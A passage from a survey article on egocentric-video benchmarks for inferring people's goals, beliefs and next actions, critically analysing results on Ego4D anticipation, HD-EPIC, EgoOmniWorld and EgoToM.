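| 3 | BigMac | 0.6340 | 0.6395 | 0.8649 |
| 4 | Doggeee | 0.6663 | 0.6240 | 0.8650 |
| 5 | HAI-PUI | 0.6362 | 0.6258 | 0.8663 |
| 6 | Charlie's (AntGPT) | 0.6531 | 0.6446 | 0.8748 |

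The winner's lead in action edit distance was one edit in about 45 sequences. Its main advantage was in naming objects. Its best attempt still needed about 17 edits per twenty actions on average.

One reason is that the language model predicts future actions from a mostly incorrect list of past ones. The recognition stage named both the verb and the noun correctly only 22.15% of the time, so on average fewer than two of the eight actions in the prompt are right. Better goal inference can't fully make up for these errors.

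Chu and colleagues also show an example where the model failed. The wearer had been handling screws and had just picked up a wrench. The model predicted "take wrench, put wrench" repeatedly, but the wearer actually continued the repair for a while, picked up a phone, applied cement and wiped the floor. Chu and colleagues attributed the error to the model's weak understanding of the future and planned to add a module that recognises the task.

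If the repeated pair filled all twenty places, that failed prediction would still score better than the winning system's average. Four of its actions would fall exactly where the wearer took or put down the wrench, so at most 16 edits would be needed, a distance of 0.80 or less. People pick things up and put them down a lot, and a model can improve its score by predicting this without inferring what the wrench is for. Also, five of the twenty correct labels in this example are "repair energy", a phrase no one would predict from a sensible account of the wearer's intention.

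In 2026 the group won a different Ego4D contest, the short-term challenge, with the system described in *VISTA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this contest, a model predicts which object the wearer will touch next, where it is in the picture, what the wearer will do with it and how soon. The system finds candidate objects in the last frame and uses a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 to capture the movement before it. It does not need to infer a goal, and its success has little bearing on the twenty-action problem.

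### How INSIGHT works

The group's intention-first system is INSIGHT, which Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Intention-Guided Cognitive Reasoning for Egocentric Long-Term Action Anticipation*. AAAI, a major AI conference, published the paper in March 2026.

Like the challenge entry, it first names the observed actions. It takes four frames from each of the eight segments. One program finds the hands and the objects they are touching, and another traces their outlines. A video encoder then processes both the full frame and the cut-out region, so that a small object in the hand isn't missed. Separate classifiers estimate the verb and the noun from the combined features.

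Working separately, the classifiers can produce combinations such as "drink guitar". INSIGHT corrects for this with counts of how often each verb and noun occur together in the training labels. Its score for a pair is

score(v, n) = p(v) × p(n) × ½ [P(n | v) + P(v | n)]

where p(v) and p(n) come from the classifiers, and the part in brackets comes from the counts. Suppose the classifiers give "wash" 0.6 and "fill" 0.4, and "kettle" 0.7 and "plate" 0.3. On these numbers alone, "wash kettle" comes first with 0.42, ahead of "fill kettle" with 0.28. Now suppose the average in the formula is 0.035 for washing a kettle, because people rarely do it, and 0.35 for filling one. The scores become about 0.015 and 0.098, and "fill kettle" wins. That will usually be an improvement. But if the wearer really is washing the kettle, the correction replaces what they did with what people normally do.

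The frames and the eight action names then go to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It writes its answer in three parts: reasoning about the scene, an intention, and the twenty actions.

Chu and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model writes five complete answers for each clip, and training favours those that score above their average and discourages those below it. Most of the reward is for a low edit distance. Smaller parts are for using the right format, writing in English and stating an intention similar to a reference written by GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI.

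A second program converts both intentions into lists of numbers and measures their similarity, with a maximum of 1. With Chu and colleagues' settings, a similarity of 0.7 earns about 2% of the intention reward, 0.8 earns half, and 0.9 earns 98%. The intention makes up only 5% of the task score, and a perfect match raises the score slightly more than removing one edit from the predicted sequence does.

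### What the intention step adds

INSIGHT reached an action distance of 0.8463 on Ego4D's validation set, against 0.8570 for ICVL, the best earlier system in the comparison. The difference is about one edit in every five sequences. INSIGHT was also better on nouns (0.6092 against 0.6194) but worse on verbs (0.6643 against 0.6516), although Chu and colleagues' discussion calls the verb result a slight improvement.

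These figures can't be compared with the 2025 leaderboard, which uses the test set. Other systems score quite differently on the validation and test sets, such as EgoVideo, with 0.8619 on validation and 0.8504 on test. So INSIGHT's 0.8463 does not show that it would beat the group's earlier entry, which had no intention step and scored 0.8493 on the test set.

Chu and colleagues also tested INSIGHT on EPIC-KITCHENS-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, where the task is easier. The model sees the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a video and predicts which kinds of action will occur in the rest, regardless of order. They score it by mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks the kinds of action that occur above those that don't.

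| Dataset | System | All actions | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-55 | ICVL | 43.3 | 61.6 | 33.8 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-55 | INSIGHT | 45.2 | 62.4 | 36.0 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | ICVL | 81.0 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | INSIGHT | 81.7 | 85.9 | 74.4 |

INSIGHT is ahead throughout, with its largest gain on rare actions in EPIC-KITCHENS-55. Chu and colleagues credit the reasoning and intention steps for the results on rare actions. But ICVL infers an intention too, and the two systems also differ in their visual encoders and language models. To find out what each part contributes, researchers remove one at a time and measure the damage, a procedure known as ablation. Chu and colleagues did this on Ego4D:

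| Version of INSIGHT | Action distance | Extra edits per 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8463 | – |
| No training on reference intentions | 0.8571 | 0.22 |
| No verb-noun correction | 0.8587 | 0.25 |
| No hand-object features | 0.8595 | 0.26 |
| No written reasoning or intention | 0.8612 | 0.30 |

Training on the reference intentions reduces the error by about a fifth of an edit per sequence, slightly less than either improvement to recognition does. Each version has a single score, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs, so the ranking of these small effects is uncertain.

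It is also not clear that the fifth of an edit comes from inferring an intention. The version without reference intentions still writes one, so the comparison measures only the effect of making that text more like GPT-4.1's. The text may also be closer to a list of steps than an intention. The instructions ask the model to "infer the key steps of the task", and the worked example shows someone cleaning kitchen tools. Its stated purpose, having clean tools for later cooking, appears in the reasoning part. The part labelled as the intention lists steps, including attaching a handle, shaking a whisk and hanging up a sieve. These three steps appear only in the twenty actions that follow the eight observed ones.

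Whoever wrote that example probably knew what happened next. If GPT-4.1's reference intentions are similar, the model is learning to write a rough draft of its answer before giving it. This could well improve the predictions, but it would be stronger evidence that the model plans in two passes than that it understands why the person acts. A better test would be to change the intention after the model has written it, for example from making tea to making pasta, and see whether the predicted actions change to match.

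### Whether anyone checks the intention with the wearer

The intentions INSIGHT infers are compared only with GPT-4.1's, and nobody asks the camera wearers what they intended. The wearers' later actions provide an indirect check, because a badly wrong intention should lead to bad predictions. But someone cleaning measuring tools in order to bake may take the same next twenty steps as someone cleaning them because a guest is coming, and the score would then be the same for either intention.

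The intention reward rises along with the total reward during training, which Chu and colleagues take as a sign that the two are well aligned. But the total includes the intention reward, and a model in training generally improves at several rewarded things at once. The curves show that the model learned to write what GPT-4.1 would write, but not whether GPT-4.1 was right about the wearer's intentions. Ego4D's narrators could not have determined that either, since they were outside observers.

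### Labelling goals: Ego4D Goal-Step

In *Ego4D Goal-Step*, Song, Byrne and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach by having annotators label the goals in 2,807 hours of Ego4D video. For 430 of those hours, the annotators also marked the steps and substeps, about 48,000 segments in all. In the kettle example, the goal might be "make tea", a step "boil water" and a substep "fill kettle". The labels also record whether a step was completed and how relevant it was to the goal.

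Goal labels link actions to their purposes, which the EPIC-KITCHENS action labels do not. Researchers can use them to test whether a model recognises the goal early, after only one or two steps, and whether it can distinguish steps towards the goal from distractions.

The annotators were still outsiders, and they could see how things turned out. If someone sets out to make tea, finds no tea bags and makes coffee instead, an annotator may reasonably label the whole episode "make coffee". A model that predicted "make tea" at the start would then be marked wrong, even though it had correctly identified the person's goal at that point.

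### Given the goal, what comes next?

Each question in EgoPlan-Bench, by Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023), states the goal instead of requiring the model to infer it. The model sees the progress so far and the current view, both in footage from Ego4D or EPIC-KITCHENS, and chooses the next action towards that goal from four options. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, answered about 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

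Stating the goal removes much of the uncertainty in goal inference. In the earlier kettle example, before the mug appears, knowing that the person is making tea would raise the predicted probability of the tea bag from 0.35 to 0.7. The model must still learn how people make tea and recognise how far this person has got. It could do both very well and still fail to infer that a stranger filling a kettle wants tea. The wrong options also need to be other steps of the same task, or a model could pick the only one that involves tea without using the video.

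The two abilities are nevertheless closely related, because EgoPlan-Bench comes close to testing the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. Researchers could use a model that did well to infer goals by giving it the same recording several times, each time with a different goal, and seeing which goal makes the wearer's actual next step most likely. They would still need a list of plausible goals and a prior for each.

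## HD-EPIC and EgoOmniWorld: what, how and why questions about the same recordings

People often claim that video models can recognise an action but can't explain it. Comparing scores across datasets is a poor way to check this, because the footage, clip lengths and scoring change along with the questions. HD-EPIC and EgoOmniWorld each ask several kinds of question about one set of recordings. For their reference answers about why someone acted, HD-EPIC uses the reasons the camera wearers gave, while EgoOmniWorld uses reasons that language models inferred.

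### Nine cooks who explained themselves

Perrett and colleagues followed the EPIC-KITCHENS routine for HD-EPIC. Nine people recorded whatever they did in their own kitchens for at least three days in a row, wearing Meta's Project Aria glasses, which film the scene, record sound and track the eyes. Each participant spent about 50 hours on the project but recorded fewer than five hours of video on average. They spent the rest of the time on tasks such as narrating the footage, writing out recipes and logging ingredients. The dataset contains 156 videos, totalling 41 hours and covering 69 recipes. The longest recipe took more than two days from preparation to serving.

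The participants' narrations are much richer than those in EPIC-KITCHENS. One participant brushed a bit of onion skin off the chopping board with a knife "because I don't want to accidentally eat it".

To turn the narrations into questions, Perrett and colleagues had to separate each action from its manner and its reason. They first tried language models, but these invented things too often, so they used software that analyses grammar instead. Of 59,454 narrated actions, 16,004 came with a "how" and 11,540 with a "why". About four in five actions therefore have no stated reason, or none that the software could find. People probably leave out a reason when it seems too obvious to mention or when they had none in mind, so the fifth of actions that the "why" questions cover is not a random sample.

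Most of the published examples give immediate reasons. One participant moved a stack of plates to the right hand in order to turn off the tap with the left. Another pushed a bag of potatoes along a shelf so that the fridge would close. For someone filling a kettle, the equivalent would be "to boil water", which is much closer to the action than "to have something to offer a visitor".

### How the questions work

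HD-EPIC has 26,650 multiple-choice questions of 30 types, on subjects from nutrition to the movement of objects. Each has five options, so guessing scores 20%. Four types concern individual actions:

- **What** (10,000 questions): the model sees a clip of one to three actions and picks the best description. Each distractor shares at least one verb and one noun with the correct answer.
- **How** (500): the question names the action, and the model picks the manner in which the wearer did it. The distractors are ways in which participants did the same kind of action on other occasions.
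- **Why** (500): the question again names the action, and the model picks the reason. At least two distractors are reasons that participants gave for the same action elsewhere, and any others come from actions with the same verb.
- **When** (10,000): the model gets between 30 seconds and 15 minutes of video and picks the interval in which a named action took place.

Using real reasons as distractors makes the "why" questions hard to answer from the text alone. If the question is why someone filled a kettle, the options might include "to boil water", "to rinse out the limescale" and "to check whether it leaks", all of them sensible. Perrett and colleagues tested this by giving two models the questions without the video. Both scored about 22% on the "why" questions, barely above guessing.

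"Why" questions are easier than "what" questions in one respect, because they name the action, so a model can answer them without having to recognise it in the video.

### From 43% to 75% on "why"

People find the questions fairly easy. Three people answered 600 of them, 20 of each type, and got 90.3% right overall and 92.5% on the four action types. The 92.5% comes from only 80 questions, and Perrett and colleagues do not break it down by type, so there is no human score for "why" questions alone.

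In the results published with the dataset in 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the five models tested, at 37.6% overall. *Optimizing Multimodal LLMs for Egocentric Video Understanding* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later challenge entry, reached 41.6%. *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.8% for the 2026 challenge. Its system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write notes in advance on the steps and ingredients in every recording, while an object detector indexes what is visible in each second. For each question, the system retrieves the relevant notes and frames and passes them to Gemini.

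| System | What | How | Why | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, no video | 20.1 | 30.8 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no video | 21.3 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 (2025) | 30.9 | 25.2 | 32.2 | 20.7 |
| LongVA (2025) | 36.9 | 28.4 | 37.0 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2025) | 49.3 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 30.3 |
| LLaVA-Video (2025) | 58.6 | 41.4 | 51.2 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with notes and retrieval (2026) | 76.8 | 67.6 | 75.4 | 41.7 |

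In 2025 the two stronger models scored six or seven points lower on "why" than on "what", which gives the claim some support. The 2026 system has a gap of only 1.4 points. Its "why" score is based on 500 questions and has a margin of error of about four points either way, so its "why" and "what" scores are indistinguishable.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scores about eight points lower on "how" questions than on "why" questions, probably because how an action is done depends on small details, such as which hand twists the dial. A model can easily miss these when it sees few frames, and Gemini received one per second, or about two for an average action in this dataset. Its worst score by far is for finding when an action happened, which doesn't require inferring the action's purpose.

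Predicting what comes next is also harder for the system than explaining what is happening. In another HD-EPIC test, a ten-second clip stops 0.3 seconds after the wearer's eyes land on an object they are about to pick up, and the model has to choose that object from five options. Xu and colleagues' system scores 38.9% on this test, about half its score on the "why" questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at chance in 2025. Perrett and colleagues found that models tended to pick whatever had moved recently.

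A second entry, *EgoAdapt* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), scored higher overall, at 67.2%, but averaged slightly lower on the four action types, at 64.0% against 65.4%. It used Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, without further training. When the model's two best options are close, the system reruns the question with the options in five random orders and takes a vote. This stage, which also includes follow-up checks, raised the action score from 56.1% to 64.0%. The gain suggests that the order of the options had been deciding some of the model's answers. The entry has no separate "why" score.

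The 75.4% could overstate the system's ability for two reasons. First, newer models may have trained on HD-EPIC. Its footage was recorded partly so that existing models could not have trained on it, but the videos and annotations have been online since 2025. Second, Xu and colleagues do not say which notes their system used for "why" questions. If it used notes on the whole recording, they could have included what the wearer did after the clip ended. A note that the wearer put the lemon on the scales, for example, would make it easy to answer that they picked up the pieces "to weigh them".

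In a 2025 experiment, Perrett and colleagues replaced the video with text and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the same questions. With only verb and noun labels, it averaged 31.3% on the four action types, worse than its 39.6% with video. With the participants' full narrations, it averaged 63.6%. Some of that gain came from reading the answers in the text, since the correct reasons were taken from those narrations. But the low score with labels supports the earlier point that reducing a narration to a verb and a noun discards much of the evidence about how and why people act.

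### EgoOmniWorld: wearer, action and world

In *EgoOmniWorld*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used HD-EPIC and 1,000 Ego4D videos to build a much broader set of questions. They treat everyday activity as a loop in which the wearer notices something, forms a goal, acts, changes the world, and sees the result. The loop has three components. "Ego" is the wearer's state, including what they have noticed and what they want. "Action" is what the wearer does and how far they have got. "World" is the state of everything around them.

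The benchmark has 24,166 question groups, 3,882 of them for testing. Each group is a single question or a dialogue of two to four questions. Chen and colleagues sort the groups by how many components and links an answer involves. The examples below are invented, and the scores are from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 11 models tested.

| Type | What it covers | Example | Share of groups | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
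|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | One component | What did the wearer do with the kettle? | 41.5% | 54.7% |
| Edge | A link from one component to another | Why did the wearer fill the kettle? | 39.4% | 60.3% |
| Chain | Several links in a row | How did the instructions on the packet affect how much water the wearer later poured? | 10.3% | 66.4% |
| Loop | A result that feeds back into the wearer's goal or next action | What did the wearer do when the kettle failed to come on, and why? | 8.9% | 69.3% |

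Gemini scores 61.5% overall, against 48.2% for the best open model before any training on the benchmark. Surprisingly, scores rise from Node to Loop, although a Loop question seems to demand the most reasoning. But Chen and colleagues stress that the four types are not levels of difficulty. Chain and Loop questions often come as dialogues, in which the wording of later questions can reveal part of what happened. Scores also don't rise for every model; VideoLLaMA 2, for instance, did worse on Chain and Loop than on Node.

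Language models built most of the benchmark. They first split each video into actions and recorded the goal, outcome and feedback for each, leaving the goal blank unless speech, context or later events supported one. They then attached evidence from the picture and sound, grouped related actions into episodes, wrote the questions and answers, and checked them. The researchers reviewed a random sample by hand. HD-EPIC's participants had explained many of their actions in narrations, but Chen and colleagues used these mainly to locate events in time, not as a substitute for evidence from the video. They acknowledge that some of the interpretations of intention still come from a model.

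A model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, grades each response using the question and the reference answer, but not the video. A response counts as correct if it covers every key fact requested and contains no material error.

### Purposes score higher than actions

An appendix breaks the Node and Edge results into nine categories. Action Status (what the wearer has done) and Intent Attribution (the purpose behind an action) are the closest to HD-EPIC's "what" and "why" questions. Goal Planning involves predicting the next goal or action using only what happened before a cut-off. The results below are for Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that had not yet been trained on the benchmark.

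| Category | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Test groups listed | Number the scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Effects | 42.9% | 36.7% | 235 | 49 |
| Action Status | 44.1% | 25.3% | 890 | 186 |
| World Perception | 49.6% | 21.9% | 670 | 129 |
| Intent Formation | 64.4% | 35.9% | 98 | about 90 |
| World State | 64.9% | 37.0% | 365 | 74 |
| Goal Planning | 70.0% | 30.0% | 40 | 30 |
| Ego State | 73.1% | 49.3% | 345 | 67 |
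| Action Grounding | 74.6% | 53.7% | 334 | 67 |
| Intent Attribution | 82.1% | 82.1% | 127 | 28 |

On these figures, models do better on "why" questions than on "what" questions, contrary to the common claim. Gemini gave the right purpose 82% of the time but correctly described what the wearer had done only 44% of the time. All 11 models scored at least 26 points higher on Intent Attribution than on Action Status.

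The official test set has only 127 Intent Attribution groups and 40 for Goal Planning, and the percentages seem to come from even fewer. Gemini's 82.14% on Intent Attribution is 23 out of 28, and no whole number of correct answers out of 127 gives that figure. Every other score in the same column is also a whole number out of 28. The counts in the last column of the table reproduce Gemini's Node and Edge scores too, and adding Chain and Loop gives a total of about 1,112 questions instead of 3,882.

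With 28 questions, Gemini's true accuracy on Intent Attribution could plausibly be from 64% to 92%. For Action Status, with 186 questions, the range is about 37% to 51%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Small differences between models on Intent Attribution are weak evidence, though, because a single question is worth 3.6 points. The agreement among the 11 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same few questions.

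### Are the models explaining or guessing?

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described actions correctly a quarter of the time and gave the right purpose four times out of five. If a model had to recognise an action before it could explain it, it could not score higher on "why" than on "what" for the same set of actions. The two categories cover different questions, so the scores don't strictly contradict this, but they suggest that the model often identified the purpose without following the action closely.

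The obvious route is to guess from the objects and the setting. Someone holding a sponge at a sink is nearly always cleaning something, whatever their hands are doing at that moment. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior for that setting does most of the work and the particular movements add little. This would also explain why a weak model ties with Gemini on Intent Attribution while trailing it by 19 points on Action Status and 40 on Goal Planning. Most models know what sponges are for. Training on the benchmark fits the same picture. With a light form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B went from 25.3% to 38.2% on Action Status, but gained only one question on Intent Attribution. (The same training raised its score on EgoToM, the subject of the next section, by about two points.)

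Guessing from the setting is legitimate. People do it too, and it often gives the right answer. It becomes a problem when someone has an unusual reason for what they do, because watching the person should matter most in those cases.

The way Chen and colleagues produced the reference answers probably widens the gap. When a draft answer about intention was more specific than the evidence allowed, their rules called for a more general goal. For states and actions, the rules called for the finest detail that the evidence supported. A reference purpose may therefore be as broad as "to clean the board", while a reference action may include details that a response can miss. A judge that requires every key fact will mark answers about actions wrong more often. The benchmark also leaves out purposes that the evidence did not support, so the remaining Intent Attribution questions, which make up only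 about 3% of its groups, are likely to be the clearer cases.

A further difficulty is that language models write the reference answers, answer the questions and judge the responses. If the clip shows the participant brushing onion skin off the board, a model might well write "to clean the board" as the reference answer, and the model under test might give the same answer. The judge, which has not seen the clip, would mark this correct, although the participant's stated reason was to avoid eating the skin. The two models agree because they make similar predictions about what people do in kitchens. The judge can also mark a response wrong when it gives a true purpose that the reference answer leaves out.

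Chen and colleagues flagged questions that a model could answer from the text alone, but they don't give scores by category for models working without the video. HD-EPIC does, and those scores indicate that its "why" questions can't be answered from the text alone. This makes it the better evidence here, as do its larger set of questions (hundreds instead of 28) and its use of reasons given by the wearers themselves. Its latest results don't support the claim that models can recognise actions but not explain them, at least when the action is already named and the purpose is immediate. The results also don't show that explaining an action is easier than recognising it.

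A model that scores near chance without video could still guess from the setting when it has the video. It might choose "to weigh them" after seeing only the kitchen scales, for example. Researchers could measure this by showing models a single frame from just before the action. They could also ask "what" and "why" about the same moment, since HD-EPIC has 11,540 narrations that contain both an action and a reason. The "why" question would give the time of the action instead of its name. A model that often gets the reason right for actions it has failed to identify is relying on what people usually do in kitchens. EgoIntent, covered in a later section, comes closer to this design by asking both questions about each short step.

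## EgoToM: inferring goals, beliefs and next actions

A goal explains an action only together with the person's beliefs. Someone who opens an empty cupboard may want a cup and wrongly think there is one inside. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to other people and predict their actions from them. Li and colleagues built EgoToM from Ego4D recordings to test this ability, with separate questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions.

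### What beliefs add to goal inference

Adding beliefs to Bayes' rule means inferring two hidden things at once:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

Suppose a person opens a cupboard that is empty because all the mugs are in the dishwasher. Before they open it, an observer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the person wants a mug and a 0.2 probability that they want space for new plates. Someone who wants space opens this cupboard with probability 0.3. Someone who wants a mug opens it with probability 0.8 if they think the mugs are there, and 0.01 if they know it is empty. After seeing the cupboard opened, an observer who assumes the person knew it was empty puts the probability that they want a mug at only 0.12, while an observer who allows a 60% chance that the person expected to find mugs puts it at 0.87.

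First-person video is well suited to this problem because it shows roughly what the wearer has and hasn't seen. But the relevant moment may be earlier in the video. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who has already checked the oil tank of a lawnmower and so would not think the oil is low. A model given only the last few seconds would miss this.

### How the questions were made

Nobody had recorded what Ego4D's wearers believed, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer it from the narrations. They built the benchmark in six steps:

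1. **Choosing clips.** They selected about 7,000 five-minute clips with 60 to 180 lines of narration. At least 60% of the lines had to be about the wearer, and none could carry a narrator's mark of uncertainty.
2. **Writing the correct answers.** GPT-4 Turbo read the narrations for the whole clip and picked a moment in the second half when the wearer moved on to something new. It then wrote the wearer's future goal, their next three key actions, and the belief that led to those actions. The belief had to concern the state of an object or the progress of the task.
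3. **Writing the distractors.** GPT-4 Turbo now received only the narrations up to that moment, together with the correct answers, and proposed plausible alternatives. Wrong goals could be almost anything that suited the scene. Wrong beliefs and actions had to suit the true goal, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote them in pairs, so that each belief came with the actions it would lead to.
4. **Removing giveaways.** The wrong actions contained more adverbs than the correct ones, so GPT-4 Turbo simplified them. It also kept proposing that the wearer was doing the task for a tutorial or a competition. The researchers deleted these goals, which left three options for goal questions and four for the others.
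5. **Removing questions that need no video.** GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B answered each question three times, with the options in a different order each time and no video or narration. The researchers dropped any question that either model got right more than twice.
6. **Checking by hand.** The researchers watched the clips and kept questions whose answers a viewer could infer from the footage before the chosen moment. They rejected those with partly correct distractors.

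The finished benchmark has 351 goal, 334 belief and 354 action questions, from 785 clips.

The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo included a worked example in which the wearer, called C, picks up a pair of scissors. The correct answers below come from that example. The wrong options are invented but follow the same rules.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is C's future goal? | To sew a piece of cloth | To wrap a present; to repair a book |
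| Belief | What does C most likely believe? | The thread is too thick for the needle's eye | The cloth is too long; the seam is finished; the thread is tangled |
| Action | What will C most likely do next? | Pick up scissors, trim the thread, pass it through the needle | Pick up scissors, cut the cloth, fold the edge; pick up scissors, cut the thread, put the needle away; put down the needle, pull the thread loose, wind it up |

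A glimpse of a needle would be enough to answer the goal question, but it would not help with the belief and next-action questions, because all of their answer options fit someone who is sewing.

### People and the first models

Li and colleagues tested people and models on the questions. People chose the right goal nearly 90% of the time, the right belief about 70% and the right actions about 77%. Most models exceeded 80% on goals when they had enough context, but the best model scores on beliefs and actions were only around 50%.

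Li and colleagues published many of the scores only as charts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, estimated the numbers from them:

| Who answered | What they were given | Goals | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| People | Last 5 seconds of video | 89% | 71% | 77% |
| People | Last 30 seconds of video | 88% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No video or narration | 15% | 18% | 6% |
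| GPT-4 Turbo | Frames from the last 30 seconds | 87% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Frames from all the earlier video | 83% | 45% | 42% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | Last frame only | 83% | 54% | 47% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | Frames from all the earlier video | 85% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All the earlier narrations | 82% | 44% | 48% |

The human scores come from four people at Meta, none of whom knew about the project. They answered 225 of the questions while watching the videos at 1.5 times normal speed. If the question types were evenly represented, each score is based on about 75 questions and could easily be off by eight or ten points.

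These people did no better with 30 seconds of video than with five. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra footage sometimes distracted them from the final moment. Some action questions were also easier than intended. Narrators did not mark the start of each action precisely, so the last frames sometimes show the correct next action beginning. Li and colleagues think people may have exploited this better than the models did.

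VideoLLaMA2-72B did better on belief and action questions when given a single frame than when given frames from all of the earlier video. A longer history should help if a belief question depends on something the wearer saw two minutes ago. Perhaps few questions depend on earlier events, or the model can't use them, or the decisive moment fell between two of its frames.

### How the filter affects the comparison

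The fifth step of construction removed questions that the two language models answered correctly without seeing anything of the clip. This made EgoToM harder for models, but may not have made it harder for people. About 6,400 clips reached this step, but only 1,200 belief questions remained after it. If each clip supplied one belief question, the step removed about four fifths of them. Some of the models' correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but the wording of the options probably gave away many others. About 3,900 action questions remained, so these were apparently much harder to guess.

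The filter was needed, but it selects for questions where a language model's first guess is wrong, which is why GPT-4 Turbo scores well below chance without video. The video has to outweigh a prior that favours a wrong answer. This makes EgoToM a good test of whether a model uses the footage. It also makes the gap between models and people hard to interpret, because no similar filter removed questions that people could guess. In ordinary life, the usual explanation is generally correct, so the gap might be smaller.

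### Later scores

Liu and colleagues tested newer models with 24 frames spread across all of the video before the chosen moment. The figures below come from their paper and from the supplement to *Video-Only ToM*.

| Model | Goals | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.2% | 51.3% | 44.4% |
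| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 91.5% | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with VisionToM | 91.5% | 59.8% | 57.3% |

The best models now match the four people on goals, but Gemini 3 Flash is still about 20 points behind them on beliefs and actions. Spreading the frames over several minutes may have lowered its scores, since GPT-4 Turbo's belief score was eight points higher when its frames came from the last 30 seconds.

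VisionToM, Liu and colleagues' own method, adjusts some of the model's internal signals while it answers, without changing its weights. To learn the adjustments, they compared the model's activity on normal and deliberately corrupted frames, and on correct and incorrect answers. They used 30% of EgoToM's questions for this and tested on the rest.

The comparison of answers contributed most, raising Qwen2.5-VL-72B's belief score from 43.6% to 50.9% on its own, while the comparison of frames raised it only to 45.3%. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning how the wording of EgoToM's correct answers tends to differ from that of the incorrect ones. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because adjustments learned on EgoToM also improved a smaller model's scores on MMToM-QA, a separate theory-of-mind test.

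In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on EgoOmniWorld, without any training on EgoToM, raised its overall EgoToM score from 55.95% to 58.22%. Another small model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, scored 57.51% without that training. If the test covered the full benchmark, the gain is about 24 questions. Both datasets use Ego4D footage, so the model may have trained on some of the recordings it was tested on. The overall score is also a poor measure of belief inference, because a model can get more than half the questions right by doing very well on goals and only slightly better than chance on the rest.

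Gemini 3 Flash is well behind the current frontier, so its scores probably understate what the best models can do. On *EgoActionBench* (2026), which tests detailed descriptions of actions in first-person video, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6, against 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 83.0 for human experts. Predicting someone's next action depends largely on describing what their hands are doing, so a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better than Gemini 3 Flash on EgoToM's action questions. The gain on belief questions is less certain.

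### Are goals really easier to infer?

Li and colleagues conclude that goals are easy to infer, while beliefs and actions are hard. They attribute this partly to the distractors and partly to goals being broader and less tied to a particular moment. Later results suggest that the distractors matter a lot.

Having three options instead of four explains little of the difference. If we correct for guessing by rescaling scores so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, Gemini 3 Flash scores 87% on goals, 35% on beliefs and 41% on actions.

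The content of the answer options matters more. Someone choosing between sewing cloth, wrapping a present and repairing a book needs only to recognise the activity. VideoLLaMA2-72B scored 83% on goal questions from a single frame, which suggests that many of EgoToM's goal questions can be answered this way. The checking rules also allowed some distractors that were "too broad or obviously untrue". A fairer comparison would use goal options as similar to one another as the belief options are, such as shortening a pair of trousers, mending a tear and sewing on a button.

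Liu and colleagues' experiment without answer options is the most direct test so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in its own words, and two model judges assessed each answer. An answer counted as true if none of its factual claims was wrong, and as informative if it had some substance.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no options | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 75.5% | 35.3% | 20.2% |
| Beliefs | 28.1% | 99.7% | 28.1% |
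| Actions | 21.8% | 100.0% | 21.8% |

Goals are no longer the easiest category when answers must be both true and informative. About three quarters of Gemini's answers about goals contained nothing false, but most of its answers had too little detail to count as informative. This may be caution more than inability. For a video of someone painting playground equipment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the video contained no information about future goals, although "to finish painting" would have been acceptable. The questions also unhelpfully called the wearer "the photographer named C", and LLaVA-Next-Video-7B answered from the same clip that C wanted to become a professional photographer.

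On MMToM-QA, which uses simulated scenes, Liu and colleagues' system scored higher on beliefs (70.7%) than on goals (62.0%). So there is little basis for claiming that models generally understand people's goals better than their beliefs. EgoToM supports the narrower claim that models can pick a broad goal from a short list about as well as people can.

### Whose belief is it?

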